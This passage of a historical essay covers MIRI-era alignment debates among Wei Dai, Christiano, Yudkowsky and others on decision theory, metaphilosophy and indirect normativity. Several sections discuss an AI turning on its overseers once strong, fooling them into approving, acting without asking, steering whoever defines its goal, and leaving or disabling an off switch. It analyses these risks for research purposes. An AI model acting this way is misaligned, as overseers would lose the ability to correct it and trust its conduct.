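Philosophers who had worked on similar ideas were easier to overlook. A passage quoted in Rice's timeline traces the idea of choosing whole policies to David Gauthier in 1994, and compares Dai's procedure with one that Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010. Dai's version also treated the agent as a program, which MIRI needed for AI.

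Soares and Fallenstein gave several reasons for continuing this research. Like Yudkowsky, they did not trust tests alone. They cited an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillating circuit. In a simulation it would have produced one, but on real hardware it turned the circuit board's tracks into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. They also argued that people who can't say what the best decision is, even in theory, are probably not ready to build a system that approximates it.

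They also thought that people could exploit the standard theories. In one of their examples, an AI that trades shares believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the AI's decisions learns whether the scandal is real. The researcher then asks for $100 million in either of two cases: there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. An evidential agent that receives the request treats paying as evidence that there is no scandal, so it pays. It therefore loses $100 million in 99.6% of cases and suffers the scandal in the rest, for an average loss of 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million. An AI that always refuses loses an average of only 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million.

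A causal agent would refuse, but it has a similar weakness. In a second example, the researcher can release a computer virus that will cost the AI $150 million unless it pays $100 million within a day. A causal agent would pay once the virus was out, so the researcher, foreseeing this, releases it. A UDT agent has a policy of refusing, so the researcher, who wants to be quite sure of getting the money, never releases the virus. This applies the reasoning from the counterfactual mugging to a more practical purpose, but it depends on the blackmailer being a good predictor. If every agent that pays gets attacked, refusing is still better on average unless more than two-thirds of the agents that refuse are attacked too.

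The predictor need not be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein considered an AI whose programmers can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. If the programmers match its choice 90% of the time, cooperating earns it 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points on average in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, and defecting earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

These examples show that the problem is real, but not that it was urgent. Developers have since built very capable agents by training neural networks, without defining the best decision, even in theory. Soares and Fallenstein could answer that nobody knows how such agents will behave in situations unlike their training. But even with a perfect definition, developers would still have to get a trained network to follow it.

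Some philosophers rejected the goal itself. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper, discussed Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes in *On Functional Decision Theory*. The agent can see whether the million is there, so it is certain to get $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one. Schwarz considered taking both the rational choice, although people who do so usually find only the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares thought a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent that has it. Both sides can be right about different questions, because the best kind of agent to be may not take the best action in every situation. MIRI wanted to know what kind of agent to build, and its standard seems better for that purpose.

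### Dai's later doubts

Dai himself became less sure of UDT. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai 2023), he wrote that he did not know whether it was even on the right track. He suggested that MIRI might have interested more philosophers if it had presented this line of work as a source of new puzzles instead of presenting FDT as a clear advance. In a comment he took back some of the criticism, because he had not objected when MIRI sent him its drafts. In the early days UDT had seemed to solve several problems at once, and nobody knew the remaining ones would stay open for so long.

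One of his puzzles is how UDT can account for selfish preferences. A person usually cares more about themselves than about an identical copy in the next room, but UDT assumes preferences about the world as a whole, which don't depend on which copy the agent is. Another is that people can't read their own source code, so it is unclear how they should work out which other people's decisions depend on theirs. UDT agents may also race to make commitments, since each wants to force the others to take its threats into account.

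Dai also described a large group of TDT or UDT agents that includes a few causal agents. The agents are paired at random to play the prisoner's dilemma once, and none can tell which kind it is playing against. If a tenth of them are causal agents, the others cooperate and average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points, while the causal agents defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The cooperators are right not to defect, because they all decide alike, so if one defected they all would and each would get only 1 point. But the causal agents have no reason to change either, which is a difficulty for the view that UDT is simply a better theory.

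Wei Dai had raised a similar worry in 2009. He imagined two people who each design an AI to play a single prisoner's dilemma, in which neither AI can read the other's code. Dai expected both designers to make their AIs defect. He wrote that if everyone else built AIs that cooperated, someone whose brain injury made them unconsciously choose defection would take "everyone else's lunch money". A defender of timeless decision theory (TDT) replied that a TDT agent cooperates only if its own choice makes the other's cooperation sufficiently more likely, so it would defect if it suspected that the other designer had added an exception.

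In 2023 someone answered him similarly, arguing that you always benefit when others wrongly believe that your choices match theirs. This explains why the causal agents do well, but not why they should want to change. Another researcher thought newer mathematics had made progress on several of the puzzles and supported the intuition behind UDT. Dai was unconvinced because, in his experience, an approach that looked close to solving a philosophical problem usually ran into a series of new ones. He admitted that his scepticism had once misled him badly, when he paid little attention to a message from the inventor of Bitcoin. By then he had mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it makes progress.

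## Wei Dai and MIRI on metaphilosophy and strategy

Wei Dai thought a Friendly AI would have to get more than decision theory right. In 2010 he wrote on LessWrong that its builders would need to solve either most of the open problems in philosophy or metaphilosophy itself, so that the AI could work out the rest. He expanded this argument in July 2013, in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (Dai 2013), to explain why he did not want MIRI to build a Friendly AI before people had become much more intelligent.

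Muehlhauser opened his 2012 series on strategy with Dai's question of which way people should push the future to give an intelligence explosion the best chance of going well. The first post, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, listed 25 of the questions he wanted to answer, including which problems people had to solve themselves and which they could leave to an AI.

In the comments, a researcher from the Future of Humanity Institute suggested steering AI projects towards oracles, which only answer questions. Dai replied that an oracle could easily be turned into an unfriendly AI, but that making a Friendly one would be much harder because somebody would still have to solve ethics. He couldn't see how an oracle would help with that. The researcher hoped for a period in which people knew that superintelligence was possible and began to take safety seriously, but did not say how long it might last.

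### Three ways to deal with unsolved philosophy

Some of MIRI's critics said that nobody could yet know which problems a Friendly AI would raise. Dai thought people could largely see the problems already, and that they all looked "superhumanly difficult" because they were hard in themselves, left no room for trial and error, or both. He suspected that these critics were thinking about how to stop a particular AI from causing a disaster, which does depend on what kind of AI people build. Dai was asking which AI would waste the least of the universe's potential value, a loss he called "astronomical waste", using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase.

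Such an AI would have to know which arrangements of matter are valuable, so it would need a theory of ethics. That theory depends on questions about consciousness, metaphysics and aesthetics. The AI would also need sound views on decision theory, knowledge and mathematics, or it might keep making the same mistakes forever.

For example, suppose the AI can use the same resources to support either a billion biological people or a trillion simulated ones. If it wrongly decides that simulated people are not conscious, it will support a thousandth of the people it could have. If it wrongly decides that they are conscious, it will use the resources to run simulations that experience nothing.

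Vladimir Slepnev would have been content with an AI that made people on Earth better off and left them to decide about the rest of the universe later. Dai asked how it would stop people from going into space and running private simulations full of suffering. Slepnev came to think the AI needed power over people, but not over the whole universe. Even this more modest AI would have to decide which simulations contain suffering, so it would still have to answer philosophical questions.

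Dai saw three ways for the builders to proceed, though he expected a real design to mix them. The first, which he called normative AI, was to solve all the philosophical problems themselves and write the answers into the AI. Philosophers have worked on some of these problems for centuries without settling them. The builders would also have to foresee every philosophical problem the AI might meet until the end of the universe. They already knew of a few, such as what an agent should do when someone can copy it, but Dai wondered what else they were missing.

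The builders could instead have the AI consult the minds of human philosophers, without themselves understanding how philosophers reach their conclusions. Dai called this black-box metaphilosophical AI, and gave Christiano's version of indirect normativity as an example. Dai thought such an AI would be hard to test because its builders wouldn't understand the philosophical reasoning it relied on. Dai also thought it would need superhuman abilities before it could answer its own philosophical questions. Until then, nobody could test it safely, and it was unclear what would keep it from causing a disaster.

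The last way was to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to write it as an algorithm, which Dai called white-box metaphilosophical AI. He thought this might be the most promising. So few people had tried it that their failure was only weak evidence against it, but he saw no progress and no clear hint of how to begin. He said a superintelligence might become good at philosophy without anyone's help, but he saw no way to be confident of this beforehand.

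One commenter thought Yudkowsky had come closest to the white-box approach in *Creating Friendly AI*, a long document from 2001. *Creating Friendly AI* discussed an AI that could trace its own values back to their causes and judge which causes were valid. Dai still found it largely impenetrable, as he had when he first read it. Someone else replied that it was "deprecated for a reason" and that they couldn't read it either.

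### Making people smarter first

Dai concluded that people probably couldn't solve these problems with high confidence until they had become significantly more intelligent. He suggested human cloning and embryo selection as ways to get there. He argued that both would take ordinary science and engineering, which people are generally good at and can speed up with more money, and that people could make mistakes without ending the world. He complained that MIRI had not adequately considered how much its own research might shorten the time available for this.

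Nesov agreed that the idea might work, but thought someone needed to make the case for it and that carrying it out would be much harder. Another reader expected people to find a way to raise intelligence before anyone built a general AI. This reader listed embryo screening, brain stimulation, drugs and an implant that had stored a rat's memories and played them back, but couldn't say whether any would help enough to make Friendly AI easier.

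The plan's obvious weakness is that it is slow. A child whose parents chose an embryo this way in 2013 would still be at school in 2026, when hundreds of millions of people were using general-purpose AI.

Muehlhauser responded in a LessWrong post that September. He thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could work out how to build a Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years, if they studied the right problems and were not racing against anyone. If they failed, he expected the cause to be a lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he was not confident that either kept improving with IQ above about 140. He also expected any powerful method of raising intelligence to spread widely and speed up science in general, including AI, because Friendly AI researchers could hardly keep it to themselves unless it had a terrible drawback, such as a 10% chance of cancer.

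A commenter replied that the more important question was how often a team that believed it had succeeded would be right. A team with an 80% chance of finishing an AI it considers Friendly, but only a 50% chance of being right about that, would have a 40% chance of success and a 40% chance of disaster. A more careful team with a 60% chance of finishing and a 90% chance of being right would have a 54% chance of success and a 6% chance of disaster. The commenter's question was much closer to Dai's worry than was Muehlhauser's estimate of how long the work would take.

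Dai attributed Yudkowsky's disagreement to a belief that the problems "just aren't that hard, relative to his abilities". Yudkowsky put it differently a few weeks later, in the thread under *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*. He wrote that some things may be truly impossible, perhaps including eternal life if the laws of physics are as they appear. He did not think Friendly AI was one of them, and wrote, "So I am going to try." He gave no reason in that comment for thinking that any particular problem on Dai's list was easy. His position was also compatible with Dai's, since Dai had never said Friendly AI was impossible, only that unenhanced people were unlikely to get it right.

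### Why Dai disliked the word "control"

Dai raised the subject again in the same thread when Carl Shulman used the phrase "AI control problem", which Christiano had also adopted. Dai pointed out that a person with perfect control of an AI can still be extremely dangerous, because most people are not very altruistic or rational. He also thought the phrase made safety sound like an engineering problem that could be solved in small steps, like controlling an aircraft. In his view, making a superintelligence safe amounted to solving philosophy or metaphilosophy.

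Shulman answered that Bostrom was using the term in his upcoming book and that "Friendliness" sounded silly. He also found it convenient to separate the new problems that AI raises from the old problem that nobody knows what to do with society in the long run. A reader called torekp thought this separation was a mistake, because people can live with not knowing where society should go only until something threatens to fix one answer permanently.

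They also disagreed about whether the early AIs in Shulman's plan could help with philosophy. Dai could easily imagine an AI like AIXI that was very good at achieving goals but hopeless at questions about consciousness or the foundations of mathematics. Shulman suggested that such an AI might still predict what human philosophers would conclude, and that reporting its predictions would be close enough.

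Dai assumed that people would ask the AI questions such as what Yudkowsky would conclude about second-order logic after a hundred years of undisturbed thought. He thought an AI that could answer this without any special talent for philosophy would be strongly superintelligent in other fields, and therefore highly dangerous. Shulman then proposed giving it small, checkable tasks instead, which would leave most of the philosophy to people.

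### Researchers inside the goal

In a comment on Dai's July post, Nesov proposed a way to postpone the philosophy. He noted that people could take as long as they liked over these problems if nothing threatened them in the meantime. A powerful AI could remove the threats, and it would not have to understand its final goal to protect that goal. A trustee who must carry out the instructions in a sealed letter likewise has a reason to guard the letter before knowing what it says.

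In Nesov's version, the letter is a computer program that contains a team of researchers as whole brain emulations, which are working software copies of particular people's brains. The AI's goal would be whatever the team eventually decided. Nesov also wanted the goal to refer to the state of the Earth at a recent date, so that the AI would have a reason to record that state. Otherwise it might use the Earth as raw material before learning that the researchers cared about it.

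Dai objected that the AI would need superhuman abilities to get enough computing power to run the team. He also argued that nobody could check beforehand that the team would give sane answers, and he doubted that people could get anything so complicated right on the first try.

Nesov answered that people could develop and test the emulations themselves, since these would contain no AI. They could test the AI separately by giving it simpler programs whose results they already knew and checking that it cared about those results. He was more worried about a mistake in the AI's decision theory, which would be harder to notice.

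Dai realised he had been wrong to think that Nesov, like Christiano, wanted the AI to invent brain emulation. Dai himself had once suggested waiting for emulation, until someone, perhaps Shulman, argued that people would probably build AI inspired by the brain, or crude emulations, before they could make accurate ones. Dai found this fairly convincing. Nesov agreed that waiting was risky but saw no realistic plan without emulation, even if people became somewhat more intelligent.

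Nesov answered the objection about testing quite well, but his plan depended on human brain emulation arriving before very capable AI. By 2026, developers had built very capable AIs without emulating a human brain.

Another reader suggested building several black-box AIs and trusting only the answers they agreed on. But AIs that consulted similar philosophers could share the same mistakes, so they might all fail together, as Gwern's layers of safeguards might.

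### Sotala on values in philosophy

Sotala doubted that anyone could write philosophical reasoning down as a neutral procedure. His example was the Repugnant Conclusion, which the philosopher Derek Parfit drew from apparently reasonable ideas about population. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of one trillion. Two trillion people with a welfare of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of two trillion. Anyone who wants the largest total has to prefer the second world.

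Most philosophers find this unacceptable and have spent decades looking for a way around it. Sotala pointed out that the conclusion breaks no rule of logic. People rejected it because it conflicted with their values, and then looked for a consistent theory that justified rejecting it. An algorithm could make the same judgment only if its programmers already understood those values thoroughly, but one purpose of the algorithm was to find out what people value.

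He thought this was true of the rest of philosophy too. Decision theorists start with an intuitive idea of what it means to win and look for a theory that fits it, and epistemologists do the same with truth. Sotala cited the physicist Satosi Watanabe for the point that even sorting things into groups requires a judgment about what matters.

Watanabe's result is easy to check with two swans and a duck. There are 2^3 = 8 ways to choose a group from the three birds, including all of them and none. The two swans are together in two of the eight groups, and the duck is with each swan in two groups as well. By this count, a swan is no more like another swan than it is like a duck. To say that the swans are more alike, someone has to decide that some groupings matter more than others.

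Sotala concluded that the white-box approach was a mixture of Dai's other two. The programmers would have to settle some values beforehand and take the rest from human minds that they did not fully understand. As a way forward, he suggested finding out which specialised ways of learning people have and what each evolved to do, then building an AI that learns in similar ways.

This is a strong objection for ethics. It seems weaker for a question like Dai's about whether an agent's starting assumptions rule out universes that no program could compute. People who disagree completely about what is good can still agree that an agent that wrongly ruled out such universes would never discover its mistake. Another commenter's middle position seems right. Some questions have answers only in relation to human brains, but an explicit account of how brains, culture, logic and physics bear on those questions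 would still be much better than a black box.

### Christiano's alien overseer

Christiano argued with Dai under the same post, and the longer part of their exchange probably dates from 2015. In the earlier part, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff below 10%. He expected the change from a world like today's to one dominated by superhuman AI to take years or longer, during which people could experiment. He also doubted that Dai had listed every option, since AIs might stay under their owners' control while society became better prepared.

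Dai called superintelligent AIs under human owners "a terrible idea" and wrote that he wouldn't trust even himself with one. He argued that if everybody had an obedient AI, less reflective people would use theirs to develop nanotechnology and stronger AIs, and he would have to do the same to keep up, leaving him less time for philosophy. Christiano hoped that people would coordinate. Dai replied that they had not even managed nuclear disarmament, which looked vastly easier.

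By the time of the longer exchange, Christiano had described designs in which an AI tries to earn high ratings from a human overseer. He saw no reason the AI would have to be superhuman at the start, since even a fairly weak one could learn what the overseer approves of.

Dai disagreed, arguing that a person in the AI's position could imagine being the overseer and ask what answer would seem good, because people have similar philosophical abilities. An AI that lacked those abilities would have to build a detailed model of the overseer from nothing, which he considered a superhuman achievement.

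Christiano asked Dai to imagine being the AI, overseen by a superintelligent alien with very different values and philosophical views. He thought Dai could serve the alien's values nearly as well as his own. Dai agreed, as long as he remained less intelligent than the alien. He said he would avoid anything the alien might find terrible, gather resources for it, and make sure it stayed safe and in control.

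But the aliens might come to trust him and make him more intelligent than they were. Dai thought he could then cause a disaster, either by exploiting a flaw in their system or by misunderstanding some fine point of their values. As his model of the aliens improved, he would eventually decide to save time by acting on it without asking them. If the model was slightly wrong, they would find out too late. They could have learned little about this risk from his good behaviour while he was weak.

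Christiano replied that the aliens need not make him much more intelligent in one step. Before each improvement, a version of him that was slightly less clever, or had less influence on the world, could look for flaws in the next version and report them. He couldn't think of a flaw that an AI could exploit before any weaker version could notice it, though he admitted this was not very reassuring. He also argued that a clever AI should see that the aliens would give a catastrophe a terrible rating, so it would choose a cautious plan and explain the danger of the bolder one.

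He named four ways in which this could go wrong:

- The aliens might fail to recognise a catastrophic plan when they judged it.
- The cautious plan might really be worse, even by the aliens' own standards.
- The aliens might reject a correct argument for caution.
- The AI might not think of the argument.

Dai raised a version of the second possibility. If other aliens had similar AIs, each might do better by letting its own AI take risks, although they would all have been better off if nobody had built one. He also said he would be very reluctant to give any black-box AI superhuman abilities, even after it had passed every test, unless time was running out.

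Christiano agreed that with unlimited time people should use no AI at all, and perhaps think for a very long time first. But he asked why normative AI would be safer. If its programmers made a mistake, it might behave well while it was weak and turn on them once it was strong, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". He did not see why an AI that wanted high ratings would do this. Dai answered that he had no specific failure in mind, but he expected mistakes involving huge amounts of computing power to be catastrophic and distrusted theoretical arguments that they wouldn't be.

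Christiano's reply about small steps is convincing for flaws that a slightly weaker AI can recognise and will report honestly. It is much less convincing for philosophical mistakes. If the aliens are wrong about which beings are conscious, and every version of the AI has learned its views from them, no version will recognise the mistake.

### What caution would cost

The two men also disagreed about whether careful people could compete with careless ones. Christiano thought oversight might make an AI only about 1% less productive. The overseer would not have to examine every decision, because the AI would behave well if it knew it might be examined. If an examination takes a hundred times as much work as a decision but happens once in 10,000 decisions, it adds an average of 100 ÷ 10,000 = 1% to the work.

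Dai gave the example of an AI that invents an improvement to itself. Explaining to a human overseer why the improvement is safe could easily take more work than inventing it. Even if nobody asks for the explanation, the AI still has to work out whether it could convince the overseer, while an AI with a careless owner can skip this step. He added that hardly anyone will want a 99% efficient AI if they can have a copy of a 100% efficient one.

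Christiano thought taxes or regulation could make up for a gap of 1%, and that people could even wait without losing much. If careless owners start with 10% of the world's wealth and their wealth grows 1% faster than everyone else's, then by the time the careful owners' wealth has multiplied by 1,000, the careless owners' wealth has multiplied by 1,000^1.01 ≈ 1,072. Their share is then 107 out of 1,007, or just under 11%. He acknowledged that the real situation was more complicated, because a firm with 1% higher productivity may make much more than 1% extra profit.

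Dai's objections were mostly about gaps larger than 1%, and Christiano agreed that a large gap would be a failure. They therefore disagreed mainly about how large a gap the oversight would create, an empirical question, though nobody could measure the gap at the time. Dai also thought an AI that gathered resources would constantly face moral questions, such as how hard to bargain, whether to develop a risky technology and how much animals matter. Christiano guessed that if AIs had to act in the world as it was then, a dozen or so questions would be enough for them to achieve more than 99% of what he wanted.

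Christiano finally asked why an AI couldn't learn to do philosophy from people, if people understood it well enough to write an algorithm for it. Dai answered that without the algorithm nobody could tell whether the AI had learned philosophy or "some subtly wrong version" of it, and that if people had the algorithm, it would be safer to build it into the AI directly. Neither persuaded the other, though Christiano admitted that he hadn't given an especially strong theoretical argument.

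### MIRI's answers in 2015 and 2016

In 2015 Soares, MIRI's new director, took questions on the EA Forum, a site for people in the effective altruism movement. Dai wrote that he could easily imagine MIRI's work proving irrelevant, because mainstream researchers might reach general AI by trial and error. He added that the work might also do harm by giving others ideas for building an unfriendly AI, and asked how Soares could tell whether its overall effect was good.

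Soares called this a tough question. He saw only two routes to a good future, designing a safe AI from scratch or a very large amount of global coordination, and the first looked slightly more promising to him. He expected an unfriendly AI by default, so he thought that if MIRI's research brought one closer, it would mostly make a loss happen sooner while creating some chance of winning. He would rather have ten years and systems built on solid theory than twenty years that produced "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches".

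This answer was clear, but it assumes that nothing else would improve the odds during the extra time. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 2% without MIRI's research and 5% with it, but the research brings general AI ten years closer. The research is worth doing if people would have wasted those ten years. If they would have used them to raise human intelligence, and this would have raised the chance to 10%, the research does more harm than good. Soares supported attempts to improve coordination, which might have provided that time, but he didn't discuss Dai's case for enhancing people first.

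MIRI (2016) answered questions on the same forum the following October. When Hurford asked again about the chance of success, Soares wrote that MIRI's odds were not stellar but above 1%, and that humanity's chances were fairly low. Someone else asked whose values a Friendly AI should have. Rob Bensinger replied that early systems should avoid settling hard philosophical questions "on the first go", and that something like CEV might come much later, when institutions and technical knowledge were more mature.

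Bensinger accepts part of Dai's argument, since he doesn't expect the first builders to know the answers. His answer also resembles Nesov's and Christiano's plans to make the world safe first and do the philosophy afterwards. However, Dai had argued that a merely safe AI wouldn't give people time for the philosophy, because others could copy the technology and use it less carefully.

MIRI was still doing philosophy. Jessica Taylor wrote that its ideal researcher could think about thorny philosophical problems and express parts of them in mathematics. Her example was logical uncertainty, where researchers had started with a vague question about how to reason well about unproved statements, turned it into a list of precise requirements, and eventually found a method that met many of them at once. Soares counted the result, called logical induction, as progress on two or three of the five big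 problems he had named a year earlier.

Soares also described a disagreement with Christiano about how hard it would be to make an AI safe without a principled theory of how it reasons. In 2017 Dai called Christiano's approach one of the most promising available, but thought it too early to rank it above MIRI's because it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion. He noticed that several people had looked at Christiano's ideas without writing down their objections, so each might think the one problem they had found was not so bad, unaware of the problems others had found.

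### Looking back

Taylor was much more pessimistic in 2024, after she had left MIRI and the institute had closed its team for this kind of theory. She had been among those hoping to complete "executable philosophy", Yudkowsky's name for philosophy that produces answers people can use to build an AI. They had made some progress, including logical induction, but had not come close to finishing, and she called the programme "unambiguously a failed project". She had thought failure likely since about 2017, when MIRI became more secretive. She credited Dai and Michael Vassar with seeing even earlier that a small technical team could not complete the philosophy.

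Dai deserves that credit, though the failure supports only half of his argument. It suggests that the problems were too hard for a small team in the time it had, but it doesn't suggest that more intelligent people would have solved them.

Dai asked in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (Dai 2023) why almost nobody else was interested in making AIs good at philosophy, even as general AI came closer and other kinds of safety research attracted money and talent. He was still referring readers to the 2013 post in a November 2025 essay about his own way of thinking. In a later discussion on the forum, one participant said that metaphilosophy was among the subjects safety researchers should cover and was conspicuously absent. Another agreed, but wanted a far narrower aim than solving every philosophical problem, and doubted that Dai and others could otherwise make any progress.

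## Proposals to let an AI learn what people want

Wei Dai's example of an AI that consults a philosopher's mind without understanding it came from Paul Christiano's blog. There, in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) had tried to define an AI's goal with mathematical precision while leaving the hard questions about human values to somebody else. He didn't think this was an adequate solution, but as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results.

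### A person with unlimited time

The goal depends on the conclusions of an imaginary person:

1. Researchers scan someone's brain. A mathematical definition then picks out a model of that brain, by specifying a search through possible models for one that explains the scans.
2. A second definition puts the modelled person in an environment with unlimited computing power.
3. The person thinks for as long as necessary, perhaps with copies of themselves or of other people for company, and finally produces a number.
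4. The AI acts to make that number as large as possible.

The person can simulate worlds like ours, watch what the AI does in them, and choose the number based on what they see. The AI therefore influences the number much as an agent influences the prediction in Newcomb's problem.

Nobody has to run the first three steps, because the AI only needs good guesses about the result. A later critic, in *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, compared this with defining *n* as the number of primes below 2^(2^100). No computer could count these primes, but a theorem shows that about one in every 8.8 × 10^29 numbers in that range is prime. No such theorem exists for what a person would conclude after centuries of thought.

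In the LessWrong thread *Formalizing value extrapolation*, one reader was delighted that somebody had found a workable line of attack on Friendly AI. Another compared the proposal to dealing with global warming by building a city on the moon to study it, and thought researchers might as well work on the problem now, without imaginary copies of themselves. Someone replied that the AI could start on weak hardware, since it only had to reason about the person's likely conclusions, but that it might use up the universe trying to compute the answer if rough guesses weren't good enough.

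Other readers worried that someone locked up for life with a moral question might become mentally ill after ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person could begin by creating a pleasant environment and a community. One reader responded that the person might start with an attractive companion and put off the question forever. Another thought that founding a society without letting anyone's values drift was far too hard for one person. Christiano himself raised the problem that anyone with infinitely powerful computers would realise their situation was hypothetical, and might change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

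Christiano had argued that the AI would know to avoid torturing people, because we can see that torture would probably get a low number and the AI could reason as well as we can. A reader replied with a variation that uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can compute from a file but nobody can practically turn back into the file. Suppose the researchers give the AI only a hash of the brain scans, and the definition begins with a search for the scans that produce it. The definition still picks out the same person and the same number, so torture is just as bad. But the AI can't discover this from the definition alone, because it can't recover the scans.

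This is a good objection because it shows how much the AI would have to learn from elsewhere. Christiano hoped the AI would realise it could watch people or ask them questions, but it would first have to work out that the definition had something to do with people.

An AI that would eventually understand its goal could still do a lot of damage before then. One participant called such a system an "eventually-Friendly AI". Another thought that an AI clever enough to see why it should take over the world would also see that it should do so without destroying anything. That seems too optimistic, because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gather resources, but it has no reason to be careful until it has some idea of what the person values.

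### An argument that nobody would state

The AI might also influence the person doing the thinking. If the person simulated the AI to see how it would respond to different goals, its behaviour could affect which goal they chose, and it might steer them towards an easy one. A reader suggested keeping the AI out of the simulation, but the person would eventually have to let it in because the number depended on what the AI did.

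In a later thread, *An argument against indirect normativity*, a forum member said they had found a new objection that Christiano had agreed was serious. The member withheld it because it involved "basilisks", the forum's name for arguments that a future AI could influence people through threats they can foresee. Yudkowsky had banned the subject on LessWrong.

A commenter who was almost certainly Yudkowsky, since he referred to his own work on timeless decision theory, wrote that Christiano's approach was not on the right track. He hadn't heard the new objection, but thought it was very likely either not a problem or something he had thought of years ago. He added that blackmail could let an attacker take control of many kinds of AI, not only Christiano's, and that MIRI's workshops were looking for a decision theory that would prevent this. The blackmail problem was a reason to study decision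 theory, but it didn't explain what was wrong with Christiano's approach in particular.

Another reader had thought of the objection while reading the 2012 essay but had assumed that Christiano knew about it. Forum members had failed to pass on a criticism that Christiano took seriously, partly because of Yudkowsky's rule and partly because this reader thought it too obvious to mention.

Years later, Christiano published a new version in which the AI answers questions about people living in the real world under its protection. He explained that an AI might be unable to reason about his abstract definition from 2012, and that hypothetical people very unlike real ones might reach bad conclusions. Readers had raised both problems in the original discussion.

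### Asking about one action at a time

In 2014, Christiano proposed a much simpler design, which he called an approval-directed agent:

1. The AI considers the actions it could take next.
2. It predicts how highly its overseer would rate each one after thinking about it at length.
3. It takes the action with the highest predicted rating.
4. The overseer sometimes gives a real rating, and the AI uses it to improve its predictions.

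The AI no longer needs a final goal for the whole future. Unlike an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, it would leave its off switch alone if it predicted that its overseer would give a low rating to disabling the switch. Christiano later told Dai that a fairly weak AI could begin working this way.

In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano acknowledged that scoring actions directly might not adequately replace maximizing expected utility over possible worlds. He thought this possibility was the best reason for people to study decision theory, but he was not convinced that they had to do even that work themselves rather than leave it to an AI.

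Yudkowsky mainly objected that an AI searching for highly rated actions may find one that the overseer would approve by mistake. Suppose one possible action in a million is a disaster that would get the top rating because the overseer wouldn't notice the danger. An AI that compares 10,000 randomly chosen actions has about a 1% chance of finding one, but one that compares ten million will almost certainly find one. A better search therefore makes the AI more dangerous, even if the AI predicts every rating correctly.

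Yudkowsky expected Christiano to add another layer of checking in response, and thought he would find a way for that version to kill its operator too. He wanted a fully specified design, like AIXI, so that they could work out what it would do. His request was reasonable, but his objection doesn't show that an overseer with good AI assistants would miss the same disasters as one working alone.

### Beliefs, values and the cortex

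Jacob Cannell relied even more on learning. In his 2015 LessWrong posts, he argued that the human brain is mostly a general learning machine, and that an AI could learn values as brains do. If so, it might be more useful to study how children come to care about other people than to write down a utility function.

Yudkowsky had already accepted something close to Cannell's starting point. At the October 2013 meeting with Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, he called it a "very plausible hypothesis" that most of the human cortex does more or less the same thing. But he did not think an AI could learn values as easily as it learned to see.

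Steinhardt began with three disagreements, according to Open Philanthropy's transcript. He denied that AI researchers generally regarded reflection, meaning an AI's reasoning about itself, as an important problem. He doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for MIRI's work. He also disagreed about how late in development people could add safety.

He asked why an AI's values should be more fragile than its beliefs, and Yudkowsky answered that with beliefs, "reality bites back". An AI that thinks things fall upwards will make bad predictions, and the healthy parts of the system can notice the mistake. But if something changes 10% of its values, the other 90% can't tell that the change was wrong. This is also a good answer to Cannell. Adults correct a child who learns to enjoy hurting people, but they can do this because they are stronger than the child.

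Steinhardt and Amodei were less worried by the example of smiling faces that Yudkowsky had used against Hibbard. Steinhardt called an AI that produced such faces extraordinarily dysfunctional. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would have achieved its goal, and that the programmers had misunderstood what it was trying to do.

Amodei suggested that dangerous AIs might mostly fail before they became a threat, because safety and competence might go together. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI has to work to be safe, but said it could work without being safe. He was right that the first claim does not rule out the second, but Amodei's suggestion was about what usually happens, and neither of them had much evidence about that.

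### Learning from a driver

Steinhardt pointed out that researchers already had programs that inferred what an expert driver wanted from how they drove. For example, suppose a program models the driver as choosing the route with the lowest total penalty, where each kilometre of smooth road has a penalty of 1 and each kilometre of bumpy road has a penalty of *b*. If the driver chooses 12 kilometres of smooth road over 10 of bumpy road, 10*b* must be more than 12. If the driver chooses 10 bumpy kilometres over 15 smooth ones on another day, 10*b* must be less than 15. Together, these choices imply that *b* is between 1.2 and 1.5.

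Yudkowsky asked whether the program had formed the idea of a slippery road by itself, and Steinhardt said that people had classified the roads beforehand. This is a serious limitation. If the driver also avoids a road because it passes a school, and the program has no category for schools, it may conclude that the driver dislikes the road's type of surface. Yudkowsky wanted a program with no prior information about video games that could watch someone play Super Mario and work out that the player wanted to survive.

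Steinhardt expected people to develop better methods as they gave AIs goals too complicated to write by hand. Yudkowsky asked who was working on this. When Steinhardt couldn't name anyone, Yudkowsky said he believed this would still be true in 30 years. In 2017, Christiano, Amodei and colleagues trained software to play games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips they preferred. Companies later used similar methods to make language models follow instructions. Yudkowsky had underestimated the interest in learning goals from people, though these methods don't guarantee that a far more capable AI will keep the goals people intended.

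They also argued about which human ideas an AI would learn without special effort. Yudkowsky's example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. He said that whether she was still a person was not a "natural category", meaning one an AI would form because it helps to predict things. Steinhardt replied that an AI would need such categories to predict what people would do. He thought a person's actual desires would be one of perhaps a thousand concepts in its model of that person. Yudkowsky answered that an AI that aimed only to predict approval would also learn every way of fooling people into approving.

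Steinhardt was probably right that the AI would have the concepts, as Barnett's argument about GPT-4 suggests. But Steinhardt agreed that they wouldn't guide the AI's actions by default. Developers would still have to select the right concept from the thousand and make the AI act on it.

### Keeping people involved

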